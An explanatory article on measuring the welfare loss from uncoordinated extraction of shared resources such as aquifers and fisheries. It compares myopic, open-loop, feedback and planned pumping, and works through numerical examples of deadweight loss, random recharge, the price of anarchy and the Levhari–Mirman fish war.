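# Competing Users and a Central Planner: Measuring the Welfare Loss from Uncoordinated Extraction of a Shared Resource

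## Shared stocks, their users and the planner

The economics of shared resource extraction deals with several users who draw on one stock that nature refills, such as farms over an aquifer or boats on a fishing ground. Each user decides alone how much to take, and whatever one takes is no longer available to the rest. To measure the loss from this lack of coordination, economists imagine a planner, a single manager who sets everyone's extraction to maximise the expected discounted sum of net benefits. They compare the planner's total with the total that the users reach separately and call the shortfall the deadweight loss. Published estimates of it range from a few thousandths of one percent to several hundred percent. Most of this literature is about groundwater, and its basic model consists of just a few farms and one aquifer.

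### The water balance

Take ten identical farms over an aquifer of 100 square kilometres. The usual simplification treats the aquifer as a bathtub, with one flat water table that responds at once, and equally everywhere, to pumping at any well. Let *S*(*t*) be the stock of water at the start of year *t*, *W*(*t*) the farms' total pumping, *R*(*t*) the recharge, meaning the inflow from rain and rivers, and *α* the share of pumped water that seeps back down from the fields (the return flow). Then

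*S*(*t*+1) = *S*(*t*) − *W*(*t*) + *αW*(*t*) + *R*(*t*).

Recharge is stochastic when it varies unpredictably, as rainfall does, and the farms then choose *W* before they know *R*. Much of the literature uses a constant *R*, which simplifies the arithmetic.

Farmers pay for depth rather than for volume, so the balance needs translating. Roseta-Palma and Brasão (2004), in *Strategic Games in Groundwater Management*, write it in terms of the pumping lift *L*, the distance from the land surface down to the water:

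yearly change in *L* = [(1 − *α*)*W* − *R*] / (*A* × *s*),

where *A* is the area of the aquifer and *s* its storativity, the volume of water released per unit of area when the table falls by one unit. Suppose *s* is 0.1. A fall of one metre under 100 square kilometres then releases 10 million cubic metres. If the farms pump 20 million cubic metres a year, a fifth of it returns and recharge is 6 million, the aquifer loses 10 million and the table drops by a metre.

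The water table stops falling only when pumping net of return flow equals recharge, which in this example means pumping 7.5 million cubic metres a year. Roseta-Palma and Brasão point out that this long-run volume is the same under every management arrangement, because recharge alone determines it. Management affects the depth from which the farms eventually pump and how much water they use while the table is falling.

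### User cost

If it costs $1 to raise 1,000 cubic metres of water by one metre, the farm pays $50 to raise that amount from a depth of 50 metres. This is its extraction cost. Pumping also has a user cost, which is the future benefit given up by extracting one more unit now. Nobody is billed for the user cost this year, and it is easiest to compute once the water table has settled.

An extra 1,000 cubic metres pumped today removes 800 from the aquifer after return flow, which lowers the water table by 0.08 millimetres. Every year from then on, the ten farms must lift their combined 7.5 million cubic metres through that extra distance, at an added cost of 60 cents a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of that permanent cost is $12. In symbols, the long-run user cost per unit of water is *kR* / (*ρAs*), where *k* is the cost of raising one unit by one metre and *ρ* is the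 discount rate.

The planner's rule follows. Roumasset and Wada (2012), in *The Economics of Groundwater*, define the efficient price of water as extraction cost plus user cost, and for constant recharge they derive

*p* = *c*(*h*) + [*ṗ* − *R* *c*′(*h*)] / *r*.

Here *h* is the height of the water table, *c*(*h*) the unit cost of extraction, *r* the discount rate and *ṗ* the speed at which the price is rising. Water costs less to raise from a higher table, so *c*′ is negative and the term with *R* adds to the price. The bracket divided by *r* is the user cost, which is the value the water would have gained by staying in the ground plus the higher cost of all later pumping. When the price stops rising, only the higher pumping cost remains, which gives the $12 again.

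A farm that does a tenth of the pumping bears $1.20 of this, and its nine neighbours bear the other $10.80. If the farm leaves 1,000 cubic metres in the ground, it saves them $10.80 but gets nothing from them in return, so it keeps pumping after the planner would have stopped.

### Who may take from the stock

The severity of this problem depends partly on who may use the resource. Under open access, anyone may enter. Gordon (1954) analysed this case for sea fisheries in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. Boats keep joining as long as a trip earns more than the crew and capital could earn elsewhere. Each new boat reduces the others' catch, and entry continues until the surplus is gone. Gordon argued that what people called depletion or overexploitation reflected the fact that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". A sole owner would collect that rent and would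 have reason to protect it.

Under common access, a fixed group of users may all extract from a stock that nobody owns. Most groundwater models assume this, and some water law comes close to it. Gardner, Moore and Walker (1997), in *Governing a Groundwater Commons*, describe the rule in Texas, where anyone who owns land above an aquifer may pump without limit. Outsiders must buy land to join, so some surplus remains, but among landowners the water belongs to whoever pumps it.

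Economists long used the phrase "common property" for both situations, and for a third as well. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that common property is "not 'everybody's property'". They said the term historically meant ownership by a group of equals who kept others out and often limited their own use too. English villages gave each household a quota of cows and geese for the common pasture. On this view, the unowned high seas were never common property. The distinction affects measurement because a fixed group that has agreed on quotas may already have captured much of the gain a planner could offer, and a model of unrestrained pumping would then overstate the loss.

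The best-known version of the argument, the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons", blurs this point. In it, herdsmen each add cattle to a shared pasture until they ruin it. Copeland and Taylor's *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* credits Gordon with the complete analysis of open access and Hardin with popularising the phrase. Fischel notes that Hardin's main target was population growth. Karpoff (2021) calls the article conceptually flawed and contrasts its preference for coercive remedies with the older literature on property rights. Hardin later narrowed his claim, writing in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin.

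The planner's half of the comparison, how much to pump, goes back to Oscar Burt, who in 1964 treated groundwater much like an inventory. *Optimal Resource Use Over Time with an Application to Ground Water* covers any resource that is fixed in supply or only partly renewable. It uses dynamic programming, a method that weighs the benefit of using a unit now against the value of carrying it into the next period. The result is a rule that bases extraction on the current supply, rather than a schedule drawn up in advance. A manager needs such a rule when next year's inflow is unknown. The companion study, *The economics of conjunctive use of ground and surface water* (Burt, 1964), applied sequential decision theory to surface and underground storage together, for the area that Pine Flat Reservoir serves on California's Kings River.

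### Four kinds of behaviour

The planner's total is compared with one that depends on what the modeller assumes about the users. Studies differ in these assumptions more than their titles suggest.

A myopic user ignores the future and extracts until this period's marginal benefit equals this period's extraction cost. Roumasset and Wada call the result the open-access equilibrium, though it can arise without new entrants. In an open-loop equilibrium, each user looks ahead, commits at the start to a path of extraction, and takes the others' paths as given. In a feedback equilibrium, also called a Markov perfect equilibrium, each user chooses a rule that sets extraction by the current stock, and takes the others' rules as given. Both the open-loop and feedback equilibria are Nash equilibria, so no user can gain by changing only their own plan. Planned extraction is what the single manager would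 choose.

The choice between paths and rules changes how a farm expects its neighbours to respond when it saves water. Neighbours on fixed paths don't change their pumping, but neighbours following rules pump more because the higher water table makes pumping cheaper. Negri (1989), in *The common property aquifer as a differential game*, compared the two equilibria for an aquifer under common access. In the linear case of Roseta-Palma and Brasão's model, with water quality left out, the neighbours' response affects a farm's calculation exactly as a higher discount rate would. The rate *ρ* becomes *ρ* + (*M* − 1)*γ*(1 − *α*)/(*As*), where *M* is the number of farms and *γ* is the amount by which each neighbour cuts its pumping when the lift grows by a metre.

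A numerical example illustrates the differences. The ten farms start with a lift of 50 metres. The marginal benefit of water begins at $130 per 1,000 cubic metres and falls by $4 with every million cubic metres that they pump in a year. With a discount rate of 5 percent and continuous time, the example has an exact solution for each behaviour. In the feedback case, the farms use rules that are linear in the lift.

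| Behaviour | User cost counted in the long run ($ per 1,000 m³) | Pumping at the start (million m³ a year) | Final lift (m) | Present value for all farms ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 11.08 |
| Feedback | 0.89 | 19.5 | 99.1 | 11.21 |
| Open-loop | 1.20 | 19.4 | 98.8 | 11.25 |
| Planned | 12.00 | 14.8 | 88.0 | 11.87 |

Even in the open-loop case, farms with perfect foresight close only about a fifth of the gap between myopic and planned pumping, because each farm counts only its own share of the damage. That share is a tenth here and would be half with two farms.

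Roseta-Palma and Brasão find the myopic assumption "particularly naive" where a fixed number of well owners know one another and meet every season. They also think the lifelong commitment of the open-loop equilibrium is not very realistic. But a farmer among thousands has almost nothing to gain from acting strategically, and myopia may then describe pumping well enough. Modellers often treat myopia as the worst case. This is usually right for identical users, as in the table, but Roseta-Palma and Brasão give an example where it can fail. Farmers and a town share an aquifer, and fertiliser from the fields contaminates the water, which the town has to treat. Dirtier water makes the town pump less, leaving more for irrigation. Strategic farmers therefore have a reason to welcome the contamination, which myopic farmers do not consider, and the feedback outcome can be further from the planned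 outcome than the myopic one is.

### What one user's pumping does to the others

An externality is a cost that one person's decision puts on somebody else. Extraction from a shared stock can create several at once.

The pumping-cost externality is the one calculated above. When a farm waters an extra field of alfalfa, the water table falls and every neighbour's electricity bill is a little higher the next summer.

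The stock externality arises only where an aquifer has a bottom that pumping can reach. If the aquifer is nearly empty and rests on clay, the farm next door cannot get the water that one farm takes this year at any price next year. The term can mislead, because Gardner and colleagues use "stock externality" for the rise in pumping costs.

The strategic externality arises from what users expect their rivals to do. A farmer who would like to save some water for August pumps it in June instead, knowing that the neighbour will take part of whatever remains in July. Gardner and colleagues trace this to ownership through use, under which farmers own only the water they have pumped and others can take what they leave.

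Provencher and Burt (1993), in *The Externalities Associated with the Common Property Exploitation of Groundwater*, added the risk externality, which arises when users are averse to risk. If farms irrigate from a canal in normal years and from an aquifer when the river fails, every cubic metre left underground insures all of them against drought. A farm that draws the reserve down in a wet year considers only its own protection. The buffer value of such a stock is the part of its value that comes from smoothing an uncertain supply, and a model with constant recharge leaves it out.

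In a real basin these effects arrive together, and it takes a formal model to pull them apart.

### Falling water tables and lost welfare

Deadweight loss is the planner's expected value minus the total that the users obtain without coordination, with both starting from the same stock. It is an amount of money, and the number of metres a water table falls is a surprisingly poor indicator of it.

In the example, the myopic farms lower the water table by 50 metres, increasing the lift from 50 metres to 100. The planner also lowers it, by 38 metres, because water near the surface is cheap to raise and valuable for crops, and leaving it in place forever would waste it. Only the last 12 metres of the farms' drawdown are excessive. The loss from their pumping is $0.79 million, about 7 percent of what they obtain.

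Even the excess pumping is mostly not wasted. Those 12 metres hold 120 million cubic metres of water, which the farms used to grow crops. The loss is only the amount by which the value of those crops fell short of the full cost of the water, including user cost. For the first units beyond the planner's choice, that shortfall is close to zero, because benefit and full cost are equal at that choice. The shortfall grows as the farms pump further beyond it, so a small departure from the plan causes very little loss, while a large one can cause a lot.

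If the same ten farms, with the same recharge and crops, sat over an aquifer of 1,000 square kilometres instead of 100, the table would still fall by 50 metres in the end, but far more slowly, and the farms would remove ten times as much water. Each unit pumped would lower the table by only a tenth as much, so the long-run user cost would drop from $12 to $1.20, and the planner would let the table fall by 48.8 metres. The loss would shrink to 0.14 percent. This near-equality between planned and competitive pumping in a large aquifer is known as the Gisser–Sánchez effect.

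Roumasset and Wada go further and argue that a planner may reasonably run an aquifer down to exhaustion where demand and storage are high relative to recharge and another source of water exists. Depletion alone therefore does not prove waste, and a nearly full aquifer may still be badly managed. If a coastal water table stands just above the level at which seawater enters the wells, a further drop of perhaps a metre can permanently spoil the whole supply. Well records would show only that small drop, even though the aquifer could have lost most of its value.

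## Computing the loss when recharge is random

When recharge is constant, each kind of behaviour produces one path for the water table, and a modeller can compare the paths directly. Random recharge makes many paths possible, and the right amount to pump differs between a dry decade and a wet one, so the planner and the users all need rules that set pumping according to the stock. The modeller then compares the average results of those rules over the possible sequences of recharge. Burt's dynamic programming makes this manageable by solving for one period's pumping at a time.

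### The planner's equation and the user's

Suppose *N* identical users share a stock *S*. In each period a user pumps *q* and earns a net benefit *π*(*q*, *S*), which is crop income minus the cost of pumping. Recharge *R* arrives after pumping. The discount factor *β* is the present value of a dollar received one period later, and E is the probability-weighted average over recharge outcomes. We ignore return flow to keep the algebra short.

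Let *W*(*S*) be the most that all the users together can expect to earn from now on, starting from *S*. The planner's Bellman equation is

*W*(*S*) = max over *q* of { *N* *π*(*q*, *S*) + *β* E[*W*(*S* − *Nq* + *R*)] }.

The first term is this period's benefit, and the second is the value of the stock that remains. A single user solves a similar equation, in which only that user's benefit appears and the neighbours' pumping is outside the user's control. If each neighbour follows a rule *g*(*S*), the user's equation is

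*V*(*S*) = max over *q* of { *π*(*q*, *S*) + *β* E[*V*(*S* − *q* − (*N* − 1)*g*(*S*) + *R*)] }.

The rule *g* is a feedback equilibrium if the best *q* in this equation equals *g*(*S*) at every level of the stock.

To compare the two problems, write *w* = *W*/*N* for the planner's value per user and *S*′ for next period's stock. At the best choice of *q*,

- for a user, marginal benefit now = *β* E[*V*′(*S*′)];
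- for the planner, marginal benefit now = *β* × *N* × E[*w*′(*S*′)].

In each condition, the right-hand side is the user cost. The planner multiplies the marginal value of stock by *N* because another unit left in the ground benefits all *N* users, whereas each user counts only their own benefit. Laukkanen and Koundouri (2006), in *Competition versus cooperation in groundwater extraction*, derive the same pair of conditions for two unequal groups of farmers, one with efficient irrigation and one whose fields let more water seep back into the ground. Their planner adds up the marginal values of all farmers in both groups.

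The functions *V*′ and *w*′ also differ, because each assumes that the same behaviour will continue. Differentiating the user's equation gives

*V*′(*S*) = *π*<sub>S</sub> + *β* [1 − (*N* − 1)*g*′(*S*)] E[*V*′(*S*′)],

where *π*<sub>S</sub> is the saving in this period's pumping cost from having one more unit of stock. The planner's version has no square bracket. If nine neighbours each respond to an extra unit of stock by pumping 0.02 units more, the bracket equals 0.82, so a user who saves a unit expects to keep only 82 percent of it for the following period. This is the strategic externality. Laukkanen and Koundouri leave the bracket out of their formula for a farmer's marginal value, although a full feedback equilibrium requires it.

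Studies also differ in what they treat as random. Laukkanen and Koundouri let uncertain rain refill the aquifer directly. Merrill and Guilfoos (2017), in *Optimal Groundwater Extraction under Uncertainty and a Spatial Stock Externality*, hold recharge at its long-run average, reasoning that water from many different years reaches a deep well at once. In their model, rain changes how much irrigation crops need, and farmers see the year's rain before they pump. Zhang and Sato (2024), in *Conjunctive surface water and groundwater management in a multiple user environment*, also fix recharge but make river flow random. In the last two models, the value function depends on the current rain or river flow as well as the stock, and the best rule is to pump more in a dry year than in a wet one at the same water level.

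### From the equations to a number

A few games have exact solutions, including a well-known fishery game with logarithmic utility. Most others have to be solved numerically, which takes roughly six steps.

1. Divide the range of the stock into a grid, for example 200 water levels between empty and full.
2. List the possible amounts of recharge and the probability of each.
3. Solve the planner's equation by value iteration. Start with any guess for *W*, such as zero everywhere. At each grid level, try the feasible amounts of pumping, keep the one with the highest right-hand side, and enter that value as the new *W*. Repeat until *W* stops changing.
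4. Find the equilibrium rule. Guess a rule, assume that *N* − 1 users follow it, and solve the remaining user's problem. Put the answer in place of the guess and repeat until the best reply to the rule is the rule itself.
5. Draw a long series of recharge at random. Run the planner's rule, the equilibrium rule and the myopic rule through that same series from the same starting stock, and add up the discounted benefits. Do this for many series.
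6. Subtract the users' average total from the planner's.

Merrill and Guilfoos used this approach for part of the Ogallala aquifer in northwest Kansas. They sorted the annual rainfall at a gauge in Colby into three levels (1.25, 1.58 and 2 feet), each with a probability of about a third. In a second version, dry years tended to follow one another, so the chance of low rain was 40 percent after a dry year, compared with 35 percent overall. They solved the planner's problem on a grid of water heights and simulated 500 years of pumping 1,000 times. Because the competitive farmers in their model are myopic, Merrill and Guilfoos did not need step 4.

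Their results also show why every regime should face the same rainfall draws. With random rain, the planner's total averaged $6.785 billion and the myopic farmers' total $6.589 billion, each with a standard error of about $94 million. The standard error of the difference was only $6 million, because a wet run raises both totals and most of the variation cancels. With separate draws for the two regimes, it would have been about $133 million, more than half of the $196 million difference they were trying to measure.

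Step 3 is guaranteed to converge because there is a single decision-maker. Each pass multiplies the largest error in *W* by at most the discount factor *β*, so when *β* is 0.96, about 113 passes are enough to make the error a hundred times smaller. Step 4 has no such guarantee. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026) explain in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* that one user's best decision depends on the others' strategies, and that if a game has several equilibria, the iteration may never settle on one. Even a game with quadratic payoffs and a linear equation for the stock can have nonlinear equilibria as well as the linear one.

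Cai and colleagues propose a method that updates the rule and the value function together and blends each new value function with the previous one. Testing it on a lake shared by several polluters, they found feedback equilibria that can come close to the cooperative outcome, but they warn that the method may not find the equilibrium with the highest welfare. A published loss therefore applies only to the equilibrium that the modeller's program found, and another equilibrium of the same model might have a much smaller or larger loss.

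A fixed final date can remove this ambiguity. The modeller solves the last period first, where there is no future to consider, and then works backwards. Zhang and Sato prove that with quadratic benefits this procedure gives exactly one feedback equilibrium in their 36-month model.

A modeller can also test a rule after finding it. QuantEcon's open lecture *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* does this for two competing firms. It holds one firm's rule fixed, solves the other firm's problem separately, and compares the result with the rule from the equilibrium program. The coefficients agreed to seven decimal places. This confirms that the two rules form an equilibrium but does not rule out other equilibria.

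### A two-period example

The calculation is short when there are only two periods. Ten users each earn *zq* − *q*²/2 from pumping *q* units in a period, where *z* is the net value of the first unit pumped. When the water table falls, *z* falls too, because pumping costs more. In period 1, *z* is 10. Each unit pumped by any user lowers next period's *z* by 0.05, and recharge raises it by 1 or 3 with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.9. Users know *z* when they choose how much to pump, but in period 1 they don't know what the recharge will be.

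The calculation starts with period 2. This is the last period, so both the users and the planner pump until the marginal benefit *z* − *q* is zero. Each user pumps *q* = *z* and earns *z*²/2, so the marginal value of a higher *z* in period 2 is *z*.

If everyone pumps *q* in period 1, the expected *z* for period 2 is 10 + 2 − 0.05 × 10*q* = 12 − 0.5*q*. Each of the three kinds of behaviour leads to its own condition.

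- Myopic users ignore period 2 and set 10 − *q* = 0, so *q* = 10.
- In equilibrium, each user counts the damage to one user: 10 − *q* = 0.9 × 0.05 × (12 − 0.5*q*), so *q* = 9.68.
- The planner counts the damage to all ten: 10 − *q* = 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 × (12 − 0.5*q*), so *q* = 5.94.

The table gives the results per user. The second period's benefit is the average of *z*²/2 over the two recharge outcomes, multiplied by 0.9.

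| Behaviour | Pumping in period 1 | Benefit in period 1 | *z* in period 2 (low or high recharge) | Discounted expected benefit in period 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 10.00 | 50.00 | 6.00 or 8.00 | 22.50 | 72.50 |
| Equilibrium | 9.68 | 49.95 | 6.16 or 8.16 | 23.53 | 73.47 |
| Planned | 5.94 | 41.74 | 8.03 or 10.03 | 37.16 | 78.90 |

The equilibrium row adds up exactly before rounding. The deadweight loss is 78.90 − 73.47 = 5.43 per user, or 6.9 percent of the planner's value, and 54.3 for all ten users.

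At the planner's choice of 5.94, the marginal benefit in period 1 is 4.06, which equals the expected *z* of 9.03 multiplied by 0.45, as the optimum requires. To check the equilibrium, suppose that nine users pump 9.68 and the tenth cuts back to 5.94. The tenth user's expected value falls by 7.0, from 73.47 to 66.49, while the other nine gain 1.22 each, or 11.0 in total.

### When more variable recharge changes the loss

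Now let recharge raise *z* by 0 or 4 instead of 1 or 3. The average is still 2, but the variance rises from 1 to 4. Neither the users nor the planner change their pumping in period 1, because all three conditions contain only the average of *z*. The expected values each rise by exactly 1.35, to 73.85, 74.82 and 80.25, so the loss is still 5.43.

The increase comes from the second period, when users pump more if *z* is high and less if it is low. Their benefit is *z*²/2, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. An extra 3 units of variance therefore add 0.9 × 3/2 = 1.35, regardless of how much anyone pumped in period 1. The loss falls from 6.9 to 6.8 percent of the planner's value only because that value has grown.

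The unchanged pumping is an example of certainty equivalence, a result that Herbert Simon and Henri Theil published in the 1950s. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* describes it for a single decision-maker with quadratic payoffs and linear transitions, whose best rule is the same as if the future were known to equal its forecast. The variance of the shocks changes the expected payoff but not the decisions.

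The change in value depends on the curvature of the value function. In the two-period example, the curvature is the same under all regimes because behavior in the last period is the same. With a third period on the same terms, the planner's value function for the last two periods has a curvature of 1.29 and the users' has a curvature of 1.23. Widening the recharge from 1 or 3 to 0 or 4 then increases the loss slightly, from 16.02 to 16.10. The loss stays exactly the same only in the two-period case, though in a longer model of this kind the change may still be too small to matter.

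Random recharge can have larger effects only if the model is not linear-quadratic, for example because wells can run dry. Suppose the pumps in the two-period example stop working whenever *z* is below 6.5. If recharge always adds exactly 2, equilibrium pumping leaves *z* at 7.16 and the limit makes no difference. If recharge adds either 1 or 3, the same pumping leaves *z* at 6.16 in a dry year, and all the pumps stop.

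There are two equilibria in which all users pump the same amount. In one, they pump 9.82 each in period 1 and accept losing their supply if the next year is dry. The expected value is 64.71 and the loss is 14.19, or 18 percent of the planner's value. In the other, each user pumps 9, which keeps *z* at 6.5 in a dry year, because pumping more would ruin their own supply as well as their neighbours'. The expected value is 75.26 and the loss is 3.64. The physical limit doesn't change the planner's choice, which already leaves *z* at 8.03 or more. Combined with this limit, random recharge can more than double the loss or cut it by a third, depending on which equilibrium the users reach.

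Another reason is that a risk-averse farmer will hold back some water as a precaution, and will hold back more if recharge becomes more variable. In QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, precautionary saving appears once decision-makers are sensitive to risk, and ordinary certainty equivalence no longer holds. The farmer's neighbours receive part of the benefit of that saving, which is the risk externality.

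Risk aversion can also make central control an unreliable benchmark. *A Private Property Rights Regime for the Commons* (Provencher and Burt, 1994) compares central control with a system in which firms trade permits to the water in the ground. Central control does better when firms are risk-neutral, but when they are risk-averse, both arrangements fall short of the best possible outcome and either may do better than the other. A gap measured from the total under central control can then understate what better arrangements could achieve.

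Finally, the marginal value of water may be curved. In the example it rises in a straight line, so only average recharge matters. Suppose instead that one more unit of stock is worth 4 after a wet year, 6 after an average year and 11 after a dry year, as might happen where orchards die without irrigation. The unit is worth 6 if an average year is certain, but its expected worth is 7.5 if wet and dry years are equally likely. The planner multiplies the extra 1.5 by the number of users, while each user counts it once, so the planner cuts extraction much further and the gap can widen.

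In a realistic model these effects may still be small. For their Kansas aquifer, Merrill and Guilfoos found that planning would raise total profits by 2.88 percent with the same rain every year and by 2.97 to 3.01 percent with random rain. Farmers in their model who lose access to groundwater switch to dryland crops such as wheat and sorghum, whose yields vary less with rain than unirrigated corn's would. Without this fallback, the gain rose to 5.2 percent and random rain made more difference.

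### One loss, many percentages

The loss in the two-period example is 6.9 percent of the planner's value and 7.4 percent of what the users obtain in equilibrium. The choice of denominator makes little difference when the loss is this small, but a great deal when it is large. If the users obtain a tenth of the planner's total, they lose 90 percent of what was possible, and a planner could raise their income by 900 percent. Laukkanen and Koundouri report their result for the Kiti aquifer in Cyprus in both forms, stating that optimal welfare is "close to tenfold" the competitive level and that competitive welfare is 90 percent below the optimum. As long as the users earn something, the loss cannot exceed 100 percent of the planner's value, so published figures of several hundred percent are percentages of the users' own total.

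Game theorists and computer scientists often report the price of anarchy instead, which is the highest achievable total welfare divided by the total welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) uses this definition. A ratio of 1 means that selfish behaviour causes no loss, and a ratio of *x* corresponds to a loss of 1 − 1/*x* as a share of the planner's value. In the original two-period example, the ratio is 78.90/73.47, or 1.07.

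When there are several equilibria, the price of anarchy uses the worst one, while a related measure, the price of stability, uses the best. With wells that can run dry, the example has a price of anarchy of 1.22 and a price of stability of 1.05. The gap can be much larger. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) describes a game in which the optimum is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1, but other equilibria are so bad that the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

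*Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines the ratio for whatever set of outcomes the analyst considers possible, which need not be Nash equilibria. Groundwater studies usually compute one equilibrium, or simulate myopic users, and report a single gap. Readers can't infer the worst case from that gap unless the modeller has looked for other equilibria.

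The total in the denominator also depends on which income the modeller includes. Suppose each user in the example also has a business that earns a present value of 100 and needs no groundwater. The loss is still 5.43, but it is now 3.0 percent of the planner's total instead of 6.9 percent. Merrill and Guilfoos include the profits from land that has switched to dryland crops. This is reasonable for studying farming in the region, but it makes the percentage smaller than it would be for irrigated farming alone.

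Changing the starting stock can move the loss in money and the percentage loss in opposite directions. The table shows the two-period example with different initial values of *z*.

| Initial *z* | Planner's value per user | Loss per user | Loss as a share of planner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.71 | 2.24 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 78.90 | 5.43 | 6.9% |
| 20 | 284.06 | 15.95 | 5.6% |

A higher starting water table makes pumping more profitable and gives users more to waste, but the planner's value rises proportionally faster, so the loss is a smaller share of that value. Two studies of the same basin can therefore report different relative losses because one starts before large-scale pumping began and the other starts today.

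The discount rate often makes a larger difference. Planning in the Kansas model lowers profits for about the first ten years, in return for more irrigated land and cheaper pumping later. With the same aquifer, crops and farmers, Merrill and Guilfoos found a gain of 10.87 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent and 1.08 percent at a rate of 7 percent. Once the water table has settled, the planner's annual profit is nearly 9 percent higher than the myopic farmers'. Comparing profits only in that final state would give three times the gain they found at their main discount rate of 4 percent.

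A longer horizon usually increases the loss too, since the damage from early pumping lasts longer. Adding a third period to the example raises the loss from 5.43 to 16.02 per user, or from 6.9 to 15.5 percent of the planner's value. Models with a fixed final date normally treat any water left at the end as worthless, so even the planner has no reason to save water in the last period. This matters a lot over two periods, but discounting makes it irrelevant over the 500 years of the Kansas simulations.

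Zhang and Sato's users and planner discount the future by 2 percent a month, or about 27 percent a year, when they decide how much to pump. Unusually, Zhang and Sato then add up the resulting benefits over the 36 months without discounting, to treat all months alike. A planner who maximises a discounted sum does not generally maximise an undiscounted one, so a gap measured this way is not strictly the deadweight loss.

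The loss also depends on how the modeller assumes users behave. If the ten users are myopic, the loss is 6.40 instead of 5.43, or 18 percent higher. Most of the groundwater literature uses the myopic baseline, which is easy to compute because it doesn't require solving for an equilibrium. The choice makes little difference with thousands of small farms, but a myopic baseline can noticeably exaggerate the loss when a few large users share the stock.

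Almost all of these calculations also assume that planning is free. A real manager would have to meter the wells, negotiate or impose limits, and punish users who exceed them. If this costs 2 per user in the example, the gain from planning shrinks from 5.43 to 3.43, and if it costs more than 5.43, the users are better off without it. The planner is also unrealistically well informed. Merrill and Guilfoos assume that the planner knows the true probabilities of rain, and they acknowledge that mistakes about these could reduce the gain. Provencher and Burt, in their paper on the externalities of groundwater use, add that a central watermaster would not know the risk externality and so would set the wrong limits even with perfect records of every well.

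## Theory: what solvable models prove

Few resource games have exact solutions, because each user's problem depends on the other users' extraction rules. Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2012) explain in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty* that those rules can make a user's value function jagged or even discontinuous, although a single owner of the same stock would face a smooth problem. The difficulty disappears if everyone's best choice is to take a fixed share of the stock. The classic game with this property is in Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980), which they wrote with international disputes over fishing rights in mind.

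### The fish war

Let *S* be the stock of fish at the start of a year and *q* the catch of each of *N* identical users. The fish that they leave behind breed, and next year's stock is

*S*′ = *θ*(*S* − *Nq*)<sup>*a*</sup>.

Here *θ* is a random shock, such as a good or bad spawning season. The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the remaining fish less than doubles next year's stock. A catch of *q* gives a user utility ln *q*. Fishing costs nothing, the game has no final year, and everyone sees the stock before choosing a catch. As before, *β* is the discount factor.

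To solve the game, guess that a user's value function has the form *V*(*S*) = *A* ln *S* + *B* and that each rival takes a share *ω* of the stock. The user then chooses *q* to maximise

ln *q* + *aβA* ln(*S* − *q* − (*N* − 1)*ωS*),

plus terms that *q* does not affect. At the best choice, 1/*q* equals *aβA* divided by the remaining stock. In a symmetric equilibrium the user also catches *ωS*, so each logarithm becomes ln *S* plus a constant. The guess is then consistent only if *A* = 1 + *aβA*, which gives *A* = 1/(1 − *aβ*). Putting this into the condition for *q* gives each user's share:

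*ω* = (1 − *aβ*) / (*N* − (*N* − 1)*aβ*).

The planner counts the value of the remaining stock to all *N* users, which multiplies the right-hand side of the condition by *N* and lowers each user's share to (1 − *aβ*)/*N*.

From the same stock, competing users each catch *N*/*D* times as much as the planner would allow, and together they leave 1/*D* of the fish that the planner would leave, where *D* = *N* − (*N* − 1)*aβ*.

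Utility is not money, so the loss needs a unit. A convenient one is the uniform rise in catches, for every user in every year, that would make the users as well off as they would be under the planner. On a discounted average, the larger share adds ln(*N*/*D*) to a user's yearly utility, while the smaller stocks that follow take away [*aβ*/(1 − *aβ*)] ln *D*. A rise of *L* in every catch adds ln(1 + *L*). The loss *L* therefore satisfies

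ln(1 + *L*) = ln *D* / (1 − *aβ*) − ln *N*.

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.95, so *aβ* is 0.76. With two users, *D* is 1.24 and the loss is 22.5 percent. With ten users, *D* is 3.16 and catches would have to be about twelve times as large to compensate them, so the competing users are as well off as they would be with 8 percent of the planned catches.

In the first year, the ten users catch 3.2 times as much as they would under the plan, and in the second year they catch 26 percent more. By the third year their catch is 40 percent below the planned catch, and in the long run it is 97 percent below.

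Log utility accounts for much of this enormous figure, because it falls without limit as the catch approaches zero. Fesselmeyer and Santugini (2009) use the same function in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common Resource under Environmental Risk*, and concede that a year without fish is unlikely to give anyone a payoff of minus infinity. The fish war also lacks two features that protect an aquifer. Pumping becomes more expensive as the water table falls, whereas catching the last fish costs no more than catching the first. Rain also refills an aquifer however little water is left in it, but a depleted fish stock produces few young.

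### Why the shock drops out

Neither the shares nor the loss depends on the distribution of *θ*. The logarithm turns the product *θ*(*S* − *Nq*)<sup>*a*</sup> into a sum, in which the term with *θ* is a constant that does not depend on the catch. This term is part of *B*, so a riskier fishery can be worth less to everyone, but it changes the planner's *B* and the competitors' *B* by the same amount per user.

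There is also an economic reason. If next year's shock is half its usual size, each fish left in the sea today yields half as many fish next year. But catches will also be half as large, so with log utility each extra fish is worth twice as much. The two effects cancel exactly, so users have no reason to save more or less.

The same shock multiplies the planned stock and the competitive stock, so the twelvefold ratio between them holds in every possible sequence of good and bad years, not just on average. It therefore holds even if bad years tend to follow one another.

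Random recharge leaves the monetary loss unchanged in the previous section's linear-quadratic example, and randomness leaves the percentage loss unchanged in the fish war. Both results come from functional forms that modellers choose because they are easy to solve, so neither is evidence that randomness is harmless in a real fishery or aquifer.

### Splitting the loss into its parts

Open-loop play removes the strategic externality because rivals cannot react to the stock. The strategic part of the welfare loss is therefore the value of open-loop play minus the value of feedback play, and the rest of the loss is the value of planned extraction minus the value of open-loop play. Negri made this comparison for an aquifer, where the rest of the loss is the pumping-cost externality.

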